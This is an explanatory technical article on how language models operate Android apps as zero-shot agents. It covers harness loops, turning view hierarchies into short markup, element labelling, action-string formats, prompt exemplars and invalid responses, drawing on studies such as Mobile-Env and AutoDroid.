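# Language models as zero-shot agents for smartphone apps: action strings, element grounding and invalid responses

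## How a language model can operate a phone app

A phone agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone in a phone's apps. The person writes what they want, say an article on braising chicken, and the program taps, types and scrolls until the article is on the screen. Since 2023 researchers have built many such agents around large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model takes in and produces text, but an app is operated by touch, so an ordinary program called the *harness* connects the two. It describes the screen to the model in words, reads the reply and performs the corresponding touch.

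The model does not need special training on phones, but much depends on whether its reply is in a form that the harness can execute.

### The loop of screen, prompt, reply and touch

Each turn of the loop runs as follows.

1. The harness asks Android for the *view hierarchy*, the tree of interface elements that make up the current screen. Each node has properties such as its type (button, image, text box), the text on it and whether it responds to a tap. The *accessibility tree*, a version made for screen readers and other assistive software, is a close relative and can serve the same purpose.
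2. The harness shortens the tree into *screen markup*, HTML-like text with one entry per element, and gives each element a number, its *element ID*.
3. The harness builds a prompt from the task, the markup, a list of permitted actions and a record of the actions so far, and sends it to the model.
4. The model replies with an *action string*, a short text in a fixed format such as CLICK(3).
5. The harness parses the string. It separates the action's name from its arguments, looks up element 3, finds where that element lies on the screen and sends Android a touch at that spot.
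6. The app reacts, a new screen appears, and the harness begins again.

The loop stops when the task is complete or the agent has used up its *step budget*, the maximum number of actions it may take before the run counts as failed.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the prompt includes a record of past actions. If a tap has no effect, the screen stays the same. Without the record, the prompt stays the same too, and the model will most likely give the same reply again. Zhang, Chen and Yu (2023) tested an agent without the record on *Mobile-Env*, their platform for testing agents on Android apps. The agent's *success rate*, the share of tasks it completed, fell from 89% to 74%, and it fell into cycles of wrong actions more often.

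### A WikiHow task in three steps

Zhang, Chen and Yu ran their agent on WikiHow, an app of how-to articles. The worked examples in their prompt show how the loop works. In one, the task is to find out how to style "Ruby Rose hair" and open the article about it.

The app opens on its home screen, whose view hierarchy is a deep nest of nodes, many without text. The markup keeps five elements, numbered 0 to 4: the menu button, the WikiHow logo, the search button, the panel that holds the page's content and the background of the status bar. The model replies with two lines, a sentence of reasoning and then the action INPUT(2, do ruby rose hair), where 2 is the search button. The harness taps the center of that button, types the words and presses Enter.

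The app now shows a list of search results, and the harness generates new markup with new element numbers. The test platform then adds its own instruction, identifying "How to Do Ruby Rose Hair" as an article that may help. The article's title is element 3, and the markup lists it as clickable. The model replies CLICK(3), and the harness taps the title.

The article opens, and the harness reads the screen a third time. The platform monitors the view hierarchy and other operating system output for signs of the expected page, and detects that the agent has reached it. A longer task would continue, for instance to the page about the article's author.

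*Element grounding* means connecting an intention, such as "open that article", to the right element on the current screen. Element IDs reduce this to picking a number, but each number is valid for only one screen. On the home screen, number 3 was the content panel, so CLICK(3) there would have run but touched the wrong element.

A model can also fail by giving an *invalid response*, which is a reply that the harness cannot execute because of its form, its action name or its arguments. "I would tap the search button" contains no action string. OPEN(3) uses an action name that is not on the list. CLICK(12) refers to an element that does not exist on the home screen, which has only five. The harness can detect all three errors without any information about the task, but it cannot distinguish a wrong CLICK(3) from a right one in this way.

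### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Papers on phone agents use "zero-shot" in two senses. It can mean that the agent uses a general-purpose model that nobody has trained on the task, or that the prompt contains no *exemplars*, which are worked examples of a screen paired with the right action. Researchers call each exemplar a shot, so a prompt with two is "two-shot", and "few-shot" covers any small number. A strictly zero-shot agent has neither training on the task nor exemplars.

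Many of the studies cited for zero-shot agents meet only the first condition. In June 2023 Zhang and colleagues annotated two interaction steps by hand and used them as exemplars. In a larger round of tests in early 2024, most of their runs again used two exemplars, because two just fitted into the roughly 4,000 tokens (word fragments) that the open models they tested could take in. Only a few runs used none.

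An exemplar shows the model what a finished reply looks like, including the brackets, so a low count of invalid responses with two exemplars is weak evidence that the count would be low with none. Exemplars also help with the task itself. In the early 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse without them and failed every task that ended in a question about an article, because it kept browsing and never answered.

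Some cases are only partly zero-shot. Mobile-Env's prompt includes, before any exemplars, a two-line sample reply with no screen attached, which shows the format but not how to choose an element. AgentLM, one of the model families in the early 2024 tests, had extra training on decision-making tasks in general, but not on WikiHow. A model may also know the material without having been trained on the task. WikiHow's articles are probably in any large training set, as Zhang and colleagues concede, so a model might answer a question about an article from memory instead of from the screen. They had found no efficient way to detect this.

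### From one model per task to a closed loop

People automated apps long before they had language models. The survey *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the older tools as scripts and rules, used mainly for software testing and repetitive office work. These tools handled fixed sequences well, but someone had to update them whenever a layout or workflow changed.

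Machine learning made this less rigid, one task at a time. Researchers trained one model to summarise a phone screen, another to write labels for unlabelled buttons, another to map a written instruction to a sequence of taps. Each needed its own large dataset. Wang, Li and Li (2023), in *Enabling Conversational Interaction with Mobile UI using Large Language Models*, work that first circulated in 2022, put a single general model in place of the collection. They rewrote Android screens as HTML, on the reasoning that a language model's training data contains plenty of it, and tried four tasks:

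- writing the question that would get a user to fill in a given text field;
- summarising a screen;
- answering a question about a screen;
- finding the element that an instruction refers to.

With two examples per task, the results were competitive. Human evaluators rated the summaries as more accurate than those of Screen2Words, a dedicated model trained on tens of thousands of examples.

However, each of those tests was a single exchange about a single screen. The replies did not change the next screen, so an early mistake could not disrupt a later step.

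In *DroidBot-GPT* (April 2023), Wen, Wang and colleagues connected ChatGPT to DroidBot, an existing tool that generates test inputs for Android apps. DroidBot carries out each action the model chooses, and the model then receives a description of the new screen. Their prompt gives every element a phrase and every possible action a number, as in "a view 'Sort by' that can click (0)", and the model only has to return the number. The system had no task training, and the prompt as they describe it has no exemplars, so it counts as zero-shot in both senses.

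The agent completed 13 of 33 tasks in 17 open-source apps, or 39%. It did much better on shorter tasks, finishing six of the ten that needed two or three steps, five of the 13 that needed four or five, and two of the ten longer ones. Wen and colleagues also found that runs followed the correct sequence of actions for about two thirds of its length, on average, before first departing from it. So the agent more often failed after a reasonable start than on the first screen.

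Mobile-Env's 89%, from June 2023, came from text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, on 70 WikiHow tasks. The figure is 50 points higher than DroidBot-GPT's from two months earlier, but the set-ups differ too much for the gap to measure progress. The WikiHow agent worked in one app with a search function, had two exemplars, and received further instructions along the way. DroidBot-GPT worked across 17 apps with none of this help.

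### The WikiHow task set and its versions

A live app makes a poor test because its articles and search results change from day to day. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved a fixed copy of WikiHow, so that agents tested months apart use the same app with the same contents. They crawled the site outward from its home page and stored 856,045 files, about 88 GiB, including 107,448 distinct pages. During a test, a proxy server sends these files to the app in place of the live site. Because the results of every possible search can't be stored in advance, an open-source search engine, Pyserini, builds each results page from the stored articles when the agent searches.

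The tasks come from templates for actions in WikiHow, such as searching for an article, opening its author's page, checking its references, or rating, sharing or bookmarking it. A program fills in the titles and names and chains the templates into longer tasks, in which each page must lead directly to the next.

An agent fails if it has not finished within 15 steps. To see whether the set-up was fair, Zhang and colleagues had several people take the model's place. They read the text version of each screen in a terminal, with the screenshot in a separate window, and typed their actions. Most tasks took them about five steps, so the limit is around three times what a person needs and leaves room for a few mistakes.

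The name "WikiHow task set" covers three different sets. In the June 2023 version, the templates produced about 5,000 tasks, of which Zhang and colleagues ran 70 to save money. The early 2024 version has 150 tasks with an average of 2.68 stages each. People and ChatGPT supplied its more varied wording, and some of its tasks end in a question about an article.

A program scores the agent's answers to those questions by comparing each one with a reference answer and accepting it if the two are similar enough. The smallest AgentLM model passed some tasks by repeating the question, so Zhang and colleagues corrected its results by hand.

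The tasks changed again in the June 2024 version. Success rates from different versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same model, and the 89% from June 2023 is not a valid baseline for later results.

### Phone agents in late 2026

An agent can take in a screen as an image, as text or as both, a division that *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) treats as standard. By late 2026, images are the dominant input. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes two main designs: pipelines that run a company's proprietary vision model through rounds of planning, acting and checking, and open vision models trained further on recorded phone use. *GUICrafter* (Fan et al., 2026) attributes the move away from HTML and accessibility trees to the inconsistency, volatility and limited scalability of text-based methods. *PriMobiBench*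 (Cen, Cong et al., 2026) lists ten representative systems with their scores on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 task templates in 20 Android apps. Six use only screenshots, and four also use the accessibility tree. Those four have the highest scores, from 76.7% to 84.5%, but they also run on different models, so the tree may not be the reason. Phone agents are now available as products too. Google's Gemini opens an app on a virtual screen, taps through it and stops just before checkout. It started with six apps in March 2026, and by November Google's list had 134, though not all of them worked yet (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*). General agents such as Claude and Codex can also operate a real Android phone through the Google project ARTEMIS (Legouge, 2026, *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu*).

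The text-only design is still useful because it works with any language model, including small ones that cannot process images. A small enough model can run on the phone itself, which can protect privacy. Screenshot agents often use vision models that need more computing power than a phone has, so they send the screenshots to a cloud service. Cen and colleagues found that models given such screenshots could extract up to 82.5% of the private details in them. Markup sent to the same service would also contain names and messages, so the privacy gain comes from running the model on the phone or deleting private lines before sending the markup.

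A text model doesn't have to process images, but fetching the view hierarchy took two to three seconds on Mobile-Env's test machine, compared with 20 microseconds for a screenshot. Gu and colleagues gave coding agents only Android's command line, and the best of them, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld, while the best screenshot agent that they ran themselves completed 69.3%. The coding agents read terminal output, so this result is evidence for text in general, not for screen markup in particular. Screenshot agents also reply in text, with an action name and its arguments, and their replies can be just as impossible for a harness to execute.

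## Turning the screen into short text

A text-only model's only information about the screen is the harness's text description, so it can't choose a button that the harness leaves out. The harness writes this description without a language model, using fixed rules for cutting and renaming elements, and researchers use quite different rules.

### From the view hierarchy to five lines

In Android's tree, an element's *content description* is a short name that the app's developer can give it for screen readers to read aloud. Its *resource ID* is its name in the app's code. Zhang and colleagues used both in Mobile-Env, which converts a screen as follows.

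1. Dump the view hierarchy. The harness sends a command over the Android Debug Bridge, the usual link between a computer and an Android device, and receives the tree as XML, a text format of nested tags.
2. Keep the visible leaves. A leaf is a node with no other nodes inside it. The layout containers above the leaves disappear, and so do hidden elements.
3. Give each leaf an HTML tag according to its Android class. Buttons and menu items become `button`, text views become paragraphs, images and icons become `img`, and editable text fields become `input`. Everything else becomes `div`, HTML's generic box.
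4. Keep a few properties. The element's text goes inside the tag, or into a `value` attribute if the element is a text field. The content description becomes `alt`, the attribute that web pages use to describe images. The last part of the resource ID becomes `class`. The harness also copies whether the element is clickable.
5. Number the elements from 0 to give each one its element ID.

The visibility test in step 2 should check an element's size as well as its visibility flag. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that 48.7% of the nodes in Rico, a large collection of Android screens from 2017, had zero or negative area. Android still reported 1,716 of those nodes as visible.

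On WikiHow's home screen, step 2 reduces about fifteen nodes to five visible leaf nodes, and steps 3 to 5 turn these into five lines of text.

| Leaf in the view hierarchy | Line of markup |
|---|---|
| ImageButton with the description "Open navigation drawer" | `<button alt="Open navigation drawer" id="0" clickable="true"></button>` |
| ImageView named wikihow_toolbar_logo, no description | `<img class="wikihow toolbar logo" id="1" clickable="false">` |
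| ImageView named search_button, with the description "Search" | `<img class="search button" alt="Search" id="2" clickable="true">` |
| WebView named webView, no description | `<div class="webView" id="3" clickable="true"></div>` |
| View named statusBarBackground, no description | `<div class="statusBarBackground" id="4" clickable="false"></div>` |

None of the five leaves has any text of its own. The model can find the search button only because a developer described it as "Search" and gave it a sensible name in the code. Element 3 is the panel that fills most of the screen, but the markup reduces it to an empty box, so the model gets no information about what the panel shows.

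### How long a raw screen is

The WikiHow home screen is unusually simple. While building AndroidArena, a test environment for phone agents, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents*) found that the raw XML of a screen averaged more than 10,000 tokens across eight popular apps. Of the four models they tested, three could take in about 4,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 8,000, so an average screen would not have fitted into any of them, even without the task or instructions.

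Xing and colleagues' harness shortens the XML in two passes. The first deletes entries that only control layout. The second merges invisible or nonfunctional nodes into their parents, which keep any descriptive text. They report an overall reduction of 86.6%, but the token counts they list for nine screens fall by 94% in total, from 94,437 to 5,789, and by at least 90% on every screen. Gmail's inbox goes from 11,707 tokens to 1,155, and a clock screen from 7,980 to 285.

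*AutoDroid* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a phone agent from members of the DroidBot-GPT team. It reports an average raw screen of about 40,000 tokens, four times the AndroidArena figure. Raw screen size evidently depends much on the apps and the dump tool, so a percentage reduction means little without the starting point. The length of the finished prompt is easier to compare. Prompts that listed all visible leaves, in the style of Wang, Li and Li, averaged 625 tokens, while AutoDroid's averaged 339.

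Current models accept far longer prompts than those of 2023, so fitting a screen into the prompt is no longer the main concern. But the harness sends a new screen at every step, and each one adds expense and delay. At the prices Wen and colleagues paid, the shorter prompts cut the cost of 1,000 GPT-4 queries from $18.76 to $10.17. They also ran Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on a phone. On five sampled prompts, it took 36 to 65 seconds per step with the longer format and 23 to 40 seconds with AutoDroid's. The markup accounts for only part of the difference, because reply length affects the time more than prompt length does.

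### Flat list, tree or merged elements

Mobile-Env's markup is a flat list that gives the leaves in order but doesn't record which of them belong together. This is awkward on a busy screen. A page of WikiHow search results produces 55 elements for seven articles. Most articles take up eight entries: the title, three bullet points, the number of views, the word "Updated", the date and a note that an expert co-wrote the article. The markup lists the bullet points as clickable, just like the titles. A reader can tell that "41,446 views" belongs to the title above it only from the order.

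AndroidArena keeps the tree structure and shows it with indentation. On its Contacts screen, the entries for Alice, Bob, John and Zara are indented under a list described as "4 contacts", and the menu and account buttons are indented under the search bar. Each entry has an ID such as nd725, a type or resource name, the actions it accepts and its text, in a format that isn't HTML. The harness also describes states that a person would see at a glance. If a switch is off, it adds a sentence saying that the switch is unchecked and that the agent can turn it on.

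AutoDroid's markup is a list of HTML-like elements, but the harness uses the screen's element tree to decide which elements belong together before discarding the tree. In a file manager, the folder name "Alarms" and the label "0 items" are separate pieces of text inside one clickable row. AutoDroid merges them into a single button, with a line break between the two texts. It also merges elements that lead to the same screen, which it identifies by exploring the app beforehand. Merging elements and removing empty ones reduced the average number of choices on a screen from 36.4 to 13.2.

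The tags also differ. In Mobile-Env, a tag records the kind of object Android has drawn, so the search icon is an `img` with a separate attribute marking it as clickable. Four of AutoDroid's five tags correspond to actions the agent can take (click, check, scroll or type), and the fifth is for elements that accept no action. The model can therefore tell from the tag alone which actions are possible.

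These studies can't show which format works best. With GPT-4, AutoDroid chose the right action 90.9% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the agent that used the visible-leaf list, but AutoDroid's prompts also contained hints about what lies behind each button, so the gap reflects both the markup and the hints. *From User Interface to Agent Interface* (2025) describes all such rules as heuristics and proposes UIFormer, which searches automatically for a representation that is both short and complete. The older approaches it lists include Guardian, which keeps only the interactive elements, and GPTVoiceTasker, which keeps a tree. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) notes that the field has no standard way of simplifying a screen for a language model.

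### The June 2023 test of HTML against plain text

In June 2023 Zhang and colleagues tested whether HTML is the better format. They gave text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3.5, 70 WikiHow tasks, once in each of three formats.

| Format of the screen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| HTML-like markup | 89% |
| Nodes in Android's own notation | 86% |
| The same content as plain text | 1% |

The first two formats differ by only two tasks out of 70, with 62 successes (89%) against 60 (86%), and chance could easily produce that gap. There are still reasons to prefer HTML. Android's notation is longer because it spells out full class names and includes empty properties. In one run with that notation, the agent had to find an article on researching a stock. It clicked the same category several times and finally named elements 17, 10 and 18, none of which existed. With HTML, the same model found the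 search button and typed a sensible query. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands the screen less well in Android's notation, but it is a single case.

The 1% is much harder to interpret. It corresponds to one completed task, and the plain-text runs averaged 14.99 steps out of a possible 15, so nearly every run used all its steps. This agent could not work from plain text, but that doesn't show that language models need HTML. Android's notation isn't HTML and did almost as well as HTML, and DroidBot-GPT completed 39% of its tasks using English phrases.

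Those formats all give each element a number and some indication of what the element can do. Zhang and colleagues do not show the plain-text prompt, so it is unclear whether it kept the numbers. If it didn't, the model could only have guessed the number needed for a correct CLICK or INPUT. Another possible cause is that the plain-text version kept only displayed text. The home screen's five elements contain none, so its description would have been blank and the agent would have been stuck before its first search. Either cause would be enough to produce a score near zero, and neither has much to do with HTML.

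The success rate also doesn't show how the runs failed, since a model that replies with impossible actions for 15 steps scores the same as one that taps the wrong elements for 15 steps. A cleaner experiment would keep the element numbers, descriptions and clickable flags and remove only the tags. I'd guess the result would be much closer to 86% than to 1%, but the 2023 test doesn't include that condition.

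### What the markup leaves out

Some elements have no text for the harness to give the model. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of an alarm clock in *Mobile-Bench*, a set of 832 phone tasks. Most elements on the clock's screen have text, but the switch that turns an alarm on or off has none. A person recognises the switch from its shape and the alarm next to it, but Deng and colleagues doubt that a model would think of using it. They found three main reasons for inefficient runs: failure to click graphical buttons, poor scrolling and aimless exploration.

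The view hierarchy omits other content entirely. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may lack nodes in messaging and financial apps, where an agent's mistakes would matter most. The omissions sometimes help, because an app's view hierarchy also leaves out system notifications that appear over the app. Zhang and colleagues saw such notifications distract agents that worked from screenshots.

The tree can include some off-screen elements, but a harness that keeps only visible leaves discards them, so the model has to scroll to find content further down the page. Models in the AutoDroid tests rarely did. With the visible-leaf list, GPT-4 got 0.6% of the scrolling steps right and GPT-3.5 got none. AutoDroid therefore scrolls through the page itself before it queries the model, and puts everything it finds into one prompt. This saved 1.2 model calls per task on average, about 14% of the total, but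 it makes the prompt longer and has no natural stopping point in a feed that keeps loading new posts.

Reading the tree also takes time. Mobile-Env took two to three seconds per dump, so fetching view hierarchies would take 30 to 45 seconds over a run of 15 steps. The time per dump comes from an early test with an emulator on a desktop computer, so other set-ups may be faster. If the screen changes during a dump, the model may receive a description of something no longer there.

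### How many elements have no label

The alarm switch is one example of a common fault. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted missing content descriptions in two collections that researchers use to build and test phone agents. They checked 66,261 screens from more than 9,300 free apps in Rico, and 49,822 screens from AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recordings of people carrying out tasks. The AndroidControl screens came from 7,623 recordings, about half of that collection. In total, the screens they checked contained 17.4 million elements.

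Under the study's rule, an element needs a description if it shows no text and is either an image or something the user can operate. Containers and web panels are exempt. A program applied the rule. To check it, two people independently coded 300 elements and agreed on 93% of the decisions about labels.

| Elements that need a description | Described in Rico (2017) | Described in AndroidControl (2024) |
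|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Tappable graphics without text | 33.20% | 62.75% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Inputs, such as text fields and switches | 2.20% | 27.21% |

Input fields are least likely to have a name in both collections. In AndroidControl, only 30.99% have one, even when the grey hint text inside a field counts as a name. A form with three unnamed text fields would give the model three nearly identical lines, and typing an address into the wrong field would still be a valid action.

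Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution against reading the table as progress between 2017 and 2024, because the collections differ in their apps, their Android versions and the way researchers captured the screens. The gap remains under several changes to the rule, and it widens slightly, to 40.2 points, if descriptions such as "image" or "button" count as missing. These made up 10.25% of the descriptions in Rico and 1.95% in AndroidControl.

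The figures probably overstate the problem for a phone agent. Some of the undescribed images are decorative, but they can't be told apart from meaningful icons in the tree. The study also counts only content descriptions, while markup like Mobile-Env's includes resource names. For example, WikiHow's logo has no description, but the resource name in its line of markup still identifies it as a logo.

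Benchmarks may understate the problem of missing labels, because tasks built from recordings of people lean towards elements that are easier to identify. In AndroidControl, 70% of the tappable graphics without text that people touched had a description, compared with 61% of the others on the same screens. About 3.5 points of this nine-point gap come from the choice of element within a screen, and the rest from the choice of screens. Because the recordings are of people, it remains unclear how much missing labels reduce an agent's success. The length of a recording had no clear relation to the share of labelled elements on its first screen.

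### Choices for a builder

A builder first has to decide which attributes of each element to include. Text, content descriptions and the state of switches clearly belong, and resource names are an easy fallback where a description is missing. Mobile-Bench's markup repeats the app's package name in every element, which adds length without helping the model choose between elements of the same app. It includes coordinates only for areas that scroll, because its model has to output the start and end points of a scroll.

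The clickable flag is often missing from the element a user taps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each recorded tap to the deepest element under the finger. In 44% of cases, that element was not marked as clickable but one of its ancestors in the tree was. In another 18%, neither the element nor any of its ancestors was marked as clickable. A harness that copies the flag from the leaf alone will therefore label many usable elements as unusable. It should also check the leaf's ancestors and be wary of deleting everything without a flag. Listing only interactive elements, as Guardian does, also removes text that the agent may need to read, such as the body of an article.

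A flat list is adequate when every element has a distinct name. On a page with six alarms and six unnamed switches, keeping the tree can show which switch belongs to which alarm, while a flat list leaves the model to infer this from the order. Merging elements, as AutoDroid does, gives much of the same benefit in fewer tokens, but the harness must not merge two controls that do different things. For a small model on a phone, where each step can take half a minute, a merged list is a sensible starting point.

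Unlabelled elements are the hardest case. Deleting them shortens the markup but prevents the agent from ever selecting them. Keeping them under a resource name, or with the text of the row that contains them, adds a few tokens but gives the model a clue to what they do. AutoDroid can learn what a button does by pressing it in advance and recording where it leads, which takes half an hour to an hour per app. Mobile-Bench avoids some buttons by letting the agent send commands directly to an app, so that setting an alarm takes one step instead of four. Without those commands, GPT-4's pass rate on the benchmark's multi-step, single-app tasks dropped from 63% to 48%. A harness can also add a screenshot if the model accepts images. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend reporting success separately for labelled and unlabelled targets, since an overall success rate can hide the fact that an agent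 succeeds only on labelled ones.

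## Writing the prompt and the action strings

The markup is only one part of the prompt. The harness builds the rest by filling in a human-written template with the parts that change from step to step.

### The parts of a prompt

The shortened prompt below is in the style of Mobile-Env. It is for the WikiHow task about Ruby Rose hair, at the point where the agent has searched and the app shows the results.

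```
You operate an Android phone for a user, one action at a time.

Available actions:
CLICK(id)          tap an element
INPUT(id, text)    type text into an element
SCROLL(direction)  UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT
GOBACK             return to the previous screen
ANSWER(text)       answer the user's question

Reply with one action from this list and nothing else.

Task: Find out how to do Ruby Rose hair and open the article.

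Screen:
<button id="0" alt="Open navigation drawer"></button>
<input id="1" value="do ruby rose hair">
<img id="2" alt="Clear query">
<div id="3">How to Do Ruby Rose Hair</div>

Instruction: Open the article about this hairstyle.

Action history:
INPUT(2, do ruby rose hair)
```

The right reply is CLICK(3).

The role, the list of actions and the output rule ("Reply with one action...") stay the same in every call. The task stays the same throughout a run, while the harness updates the screen, the instruction and the history. In June 2023, Zhang and colleagues offered the model only CLICK, INPUT and SCROLL. By early 2024, when some of their tasks ended in a question, the list also included GOBACK and ANSWER.

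The instruction line holds the extra instructions that the Mobile-Env platform issues during a run. Someone using a phone agent in daily life would state the task once, without further instructions. The prompts for AutoDroid, DroidBot-GPT and *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) have no such line. MobiBench is a benchmark that tests agents on recorded screens and lets researchers swap one part of an agent at a time.

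Many templates also contain advice. Mobile-Env's prompt from June 2023 recommended clicking the right link, or searching or scrolling if the link wasn't on the screen. MobiBench's prompt has several sentences of advice for each action. It tells the model to open apps by name instead of looking for their icons, and to choose "finish" as soon as the goal is met. A prompt like this is still zero-shot because it contains no worked example, but it draws on a fair amount of human experience with phones.

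Zhang and colleagues also adapted their prompt to each model. They wrote LLaMA-13B's prompt in the first person ("I need to take an appropriate action"), which suits a model that continues text instead of answering messages. One exemplar included a full page of search results with 55 elements for ChatGPT, but they cut that page to 20 elements for LLaMA-13B and ChatGLM-6B. The gaps between models in that test therefore partly reflect differences in the prompts.

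AutoDroid's harness can ask the model to add `requires_confirmation=Yes` if an action might change the user's data, so that the user can approve the action first. Wen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on five apps. The model flagged about four in five of the actions that annotators considered risky, and a quarter of its flags were unnecessary. With this request in the prompt, the share of correct actions fell from 92.9% to 89.9%, and the share of completed tasks fell from 75.4% to 68.5%. Accuracy also fell by three points when the harness replaced names, phone numbers and email addresses with stand-ins before sending the prompt to the cloud. Making both changes together reduced performance no more than making either one alone, so some of the loss may be chance.

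### One action in five formats

The output rule specifies the form of the reply, and designers have chosen quite different ones. The table shows how five of these forms express two actions on the results page: tapping the article's title (element 3) and typing "pixie cut" into the search field (element 1).

| Format | Tap the title | Type into the search field |
|---|---|---|
| Function-like string (Mobile-Env) | `CLICK(3)` | `INPUT(1, pixie cut)` |
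| Blanks to fill in (AutoDroid) | `id=3 - action=tap - input text=N/A` | `id=1 - action=input - input text=pixie cut` |
| Choice from a list (DroidBot-GPT) | `4` | `2`, then `pixie cut` in reply to another prompt |
| JSON object (MobiBench) | `{"action_type": "click", "index": 3}` | `{"action_type": "input", "index": 1, "params": {"text": "pixie cut"}}` |
| Native tool call | `click` with `{"id": 3}` | `input` with `{"id": 1, "text": "pixie cut"}` |

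*Function-like strings* are short and look like program code, which is common in training data. The model can still get the action's name, the brackets, the order of the arguments or the element ID wrong. The text to type has no quotation marks around it, so a parser can mistake punctuation in the text for part of the action's syntax. In one of Mobile-Env's 2023 runs, the agent searched for "buy stocks (for beginners)", so the action string ended in two closing brackets. A parser that stopped at the first one would have left the closing bracket out of the search text.

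*Blanks* give every value a label, so the parser can find the element ID by looking for `id=`. AutoDroid offers only two action names, tap and input, because its harness does the scrolling. An ID of -1 means that the task is finished. The labels also allow contradictory replies, such as `action=tap` with text to type, or an ID of -1 with an action. The model still writes free text, so it can depart from the form. Wen and colleagues say that AutoDroid, when using the model they had trained on this format, beat older methods partly because the model kept to the format more closely.

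*A choice from a list* leaves the least room for error. DroidBot-GPT numbers the possible actions instead of the elements. On the results page the search field would take up two numbers, one for tapping it and one for editing it, so the title is number 4 in the table. The model can't try to type into a button, because the list has no such option. It can still return a number that isn't on the list, or a whole sentence, in which case the harness takes the first choice the sentence contains. This keeps the run going, but a reply like "1 and 2 won't help, so 4" would probably lead to action 1, a wrong tap that the harness could have avoided by rejecting the reply. Typing also takes a second call to the model. Wen and colleagues still list replies that didn't meet the requirements among the three kinds of failure in their tests.

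*JSON* is a standard notation for structured data, and every common programming language has a parser for it. Because the text is in quotation marks, it can contain brackets and commas without confusing the parser, though quotation marks inside it must be escaped. A JSON reply is longer than `CLICK(3)` and leaves more room for errors such as a missing brace or a misspelled key. MobiBench's format is also somewhat inconsistent, since it puts the direction of a scroll at the top level but the text to type inside `params`. The prompt includes reminders to give the index and to wrap the text in `params.text`, which suggests that models sometimes got these wrong.

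Im and colleagues adapted their prompt from M3A, the agent that Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues built for *AndroidWorld* (2025). Besides taps, swipes and typing, AndroidWorld offers a few direct commands, such as one for sending a text message. Such a command can replace a series of taps, but it also makes the list of actions longer and gives the model one more name and set of arguments to write correctly.

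Many current models support *native tool calls*. The harness declares each action as a function with a name and typed arguments, and the model service returns the model's choice as structured data. The model still generates the call token by token, but its developers have trained it to write calls in this form, and some services enforce the declared types through constrained decoding. This mostly removes errors in names and brackets, but the element ID can still be wrong. If the declaration only requires a whole number, 12 meets that requirement even on a screen with five elements, unless the harness updates the declaration with the valid numbers for every screen.

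The success rates of these projects can't show which format is best, because the projects also use different models, apps and markup. But the formats differ in which mistakes they prevent. A numbered list of actions prevents the model from pairing an element with an action it doesn't support, while the other four formats allow this unless the harness adds a check. With any of the five, the model can still choose the wrong article.

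The harness also sets the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of each token is. Zhang and colleagues used a low setting of 0.1 in June 2023. In AutoDroid's tests, GPT-3.5 chose slightly fewer correct actions at temperature 0 than at the usual 0.25, and somewhat more at 0.7. Those figures cover all errors, so they don't show how often the model broke the format.

### A line of thought before the action

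Mobile-Env's prompt from early 2024 instructs the model to write a thought on the line before the action, a pattern called *ReAct*, short for reasoning and acting. A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so the thought can influence the action only if it comes first.

Including a thought makes the reply harder to parse. When the whole reply should be an action string, the parser can reject anything else, but with a thought line it has to find the action inside a longer text that may mention other actions. For example, if the model writes that CLICK(2) had no effect and then chooses CLICK(3), a parser that takes the first action string will tap element 2 again. Labels or fixed line positions prevent this, but they add rules that a model can break. In the early 2024 tests, GPT-4 sometimes broke the format by putting an extra line break before ANSWER.

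Longer replies also take more time, especially on a phone, so Wen and colleagues left out the reasoning when they ran Vicuna-7B on one. The reasoning had still been useful in training. GPT-4 had written it for the training examples, which came from apps, and it included whether the task was already finished. The model chose 57.7% of actions correctly when trained with this reasoning, but only 20.6% when trained on the same examples without it, because it then kept marking tasks as finished.

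When the training examples contained only clicks and ticked boxes, the model got 51.9% of actions right with or without the reasoning. So the reasoning helped it less with finding a button than with judging whether the task was over. This model had training on the apps, and a zero-shot model may respond to a thought line differently.

### Exemplars and conversation turns

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of the prompt with GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 150 WikiHow tasks of early 2024.

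| Prompt | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 39 | 26.00% |
| Two exemplars | 56 | 37.33% |
| Four exemplars | 48 | 32.00% |
| Exemplars packed into one user turn | 43 | 28.67% |

Without exemplars, the model scored 0% on the tasks that ended in a question, although the action list gave the name and format of ANSWER. The list apparently wasn't enough for the model to use ANSWER at the right time. CLICK, INPUT, SCROLL and GOBACK all continue the browsing, and only ANSWER indicates that the agent has enough information to respond. A run could therefore fail even if every reply was a valid action string.

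The drop from two exemplars to four is harder to explain. A difference of eight tasks in 150 could be chance, but the losses were all on tasks in which the agent has to do something within a page, such as rating or bookmarking an article. The agent completed 25 of these 51 tasks (49.02%) with two exemplars and 12 (23.53%) with four, while it did slightly better at moving between pages. A likely cause is that a model copies exemplars as well as learning from them. If the added exemplars mostly demonstrate one kind of step, the model may take that step where another is needed. In June 2023, ChatGPT sometimes even copied an element ID from an exemplar onto a screen where the number meant something else. The added length may also have contributed, since each exemplar puts another screen between the rules and the screen the agent must act on.

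The last row concerns how the harness arranges the exemplars in messages. Chat models take a conversation as a series of messages, each marked as from the user or the assistant. A harness can present exemplars as earlier turns, with each sample screen in a user message and each sample reply in an assistant message, or it can put everything into one user message. With a single message, the success rate was 28.67%, not much better than with no exemplars.

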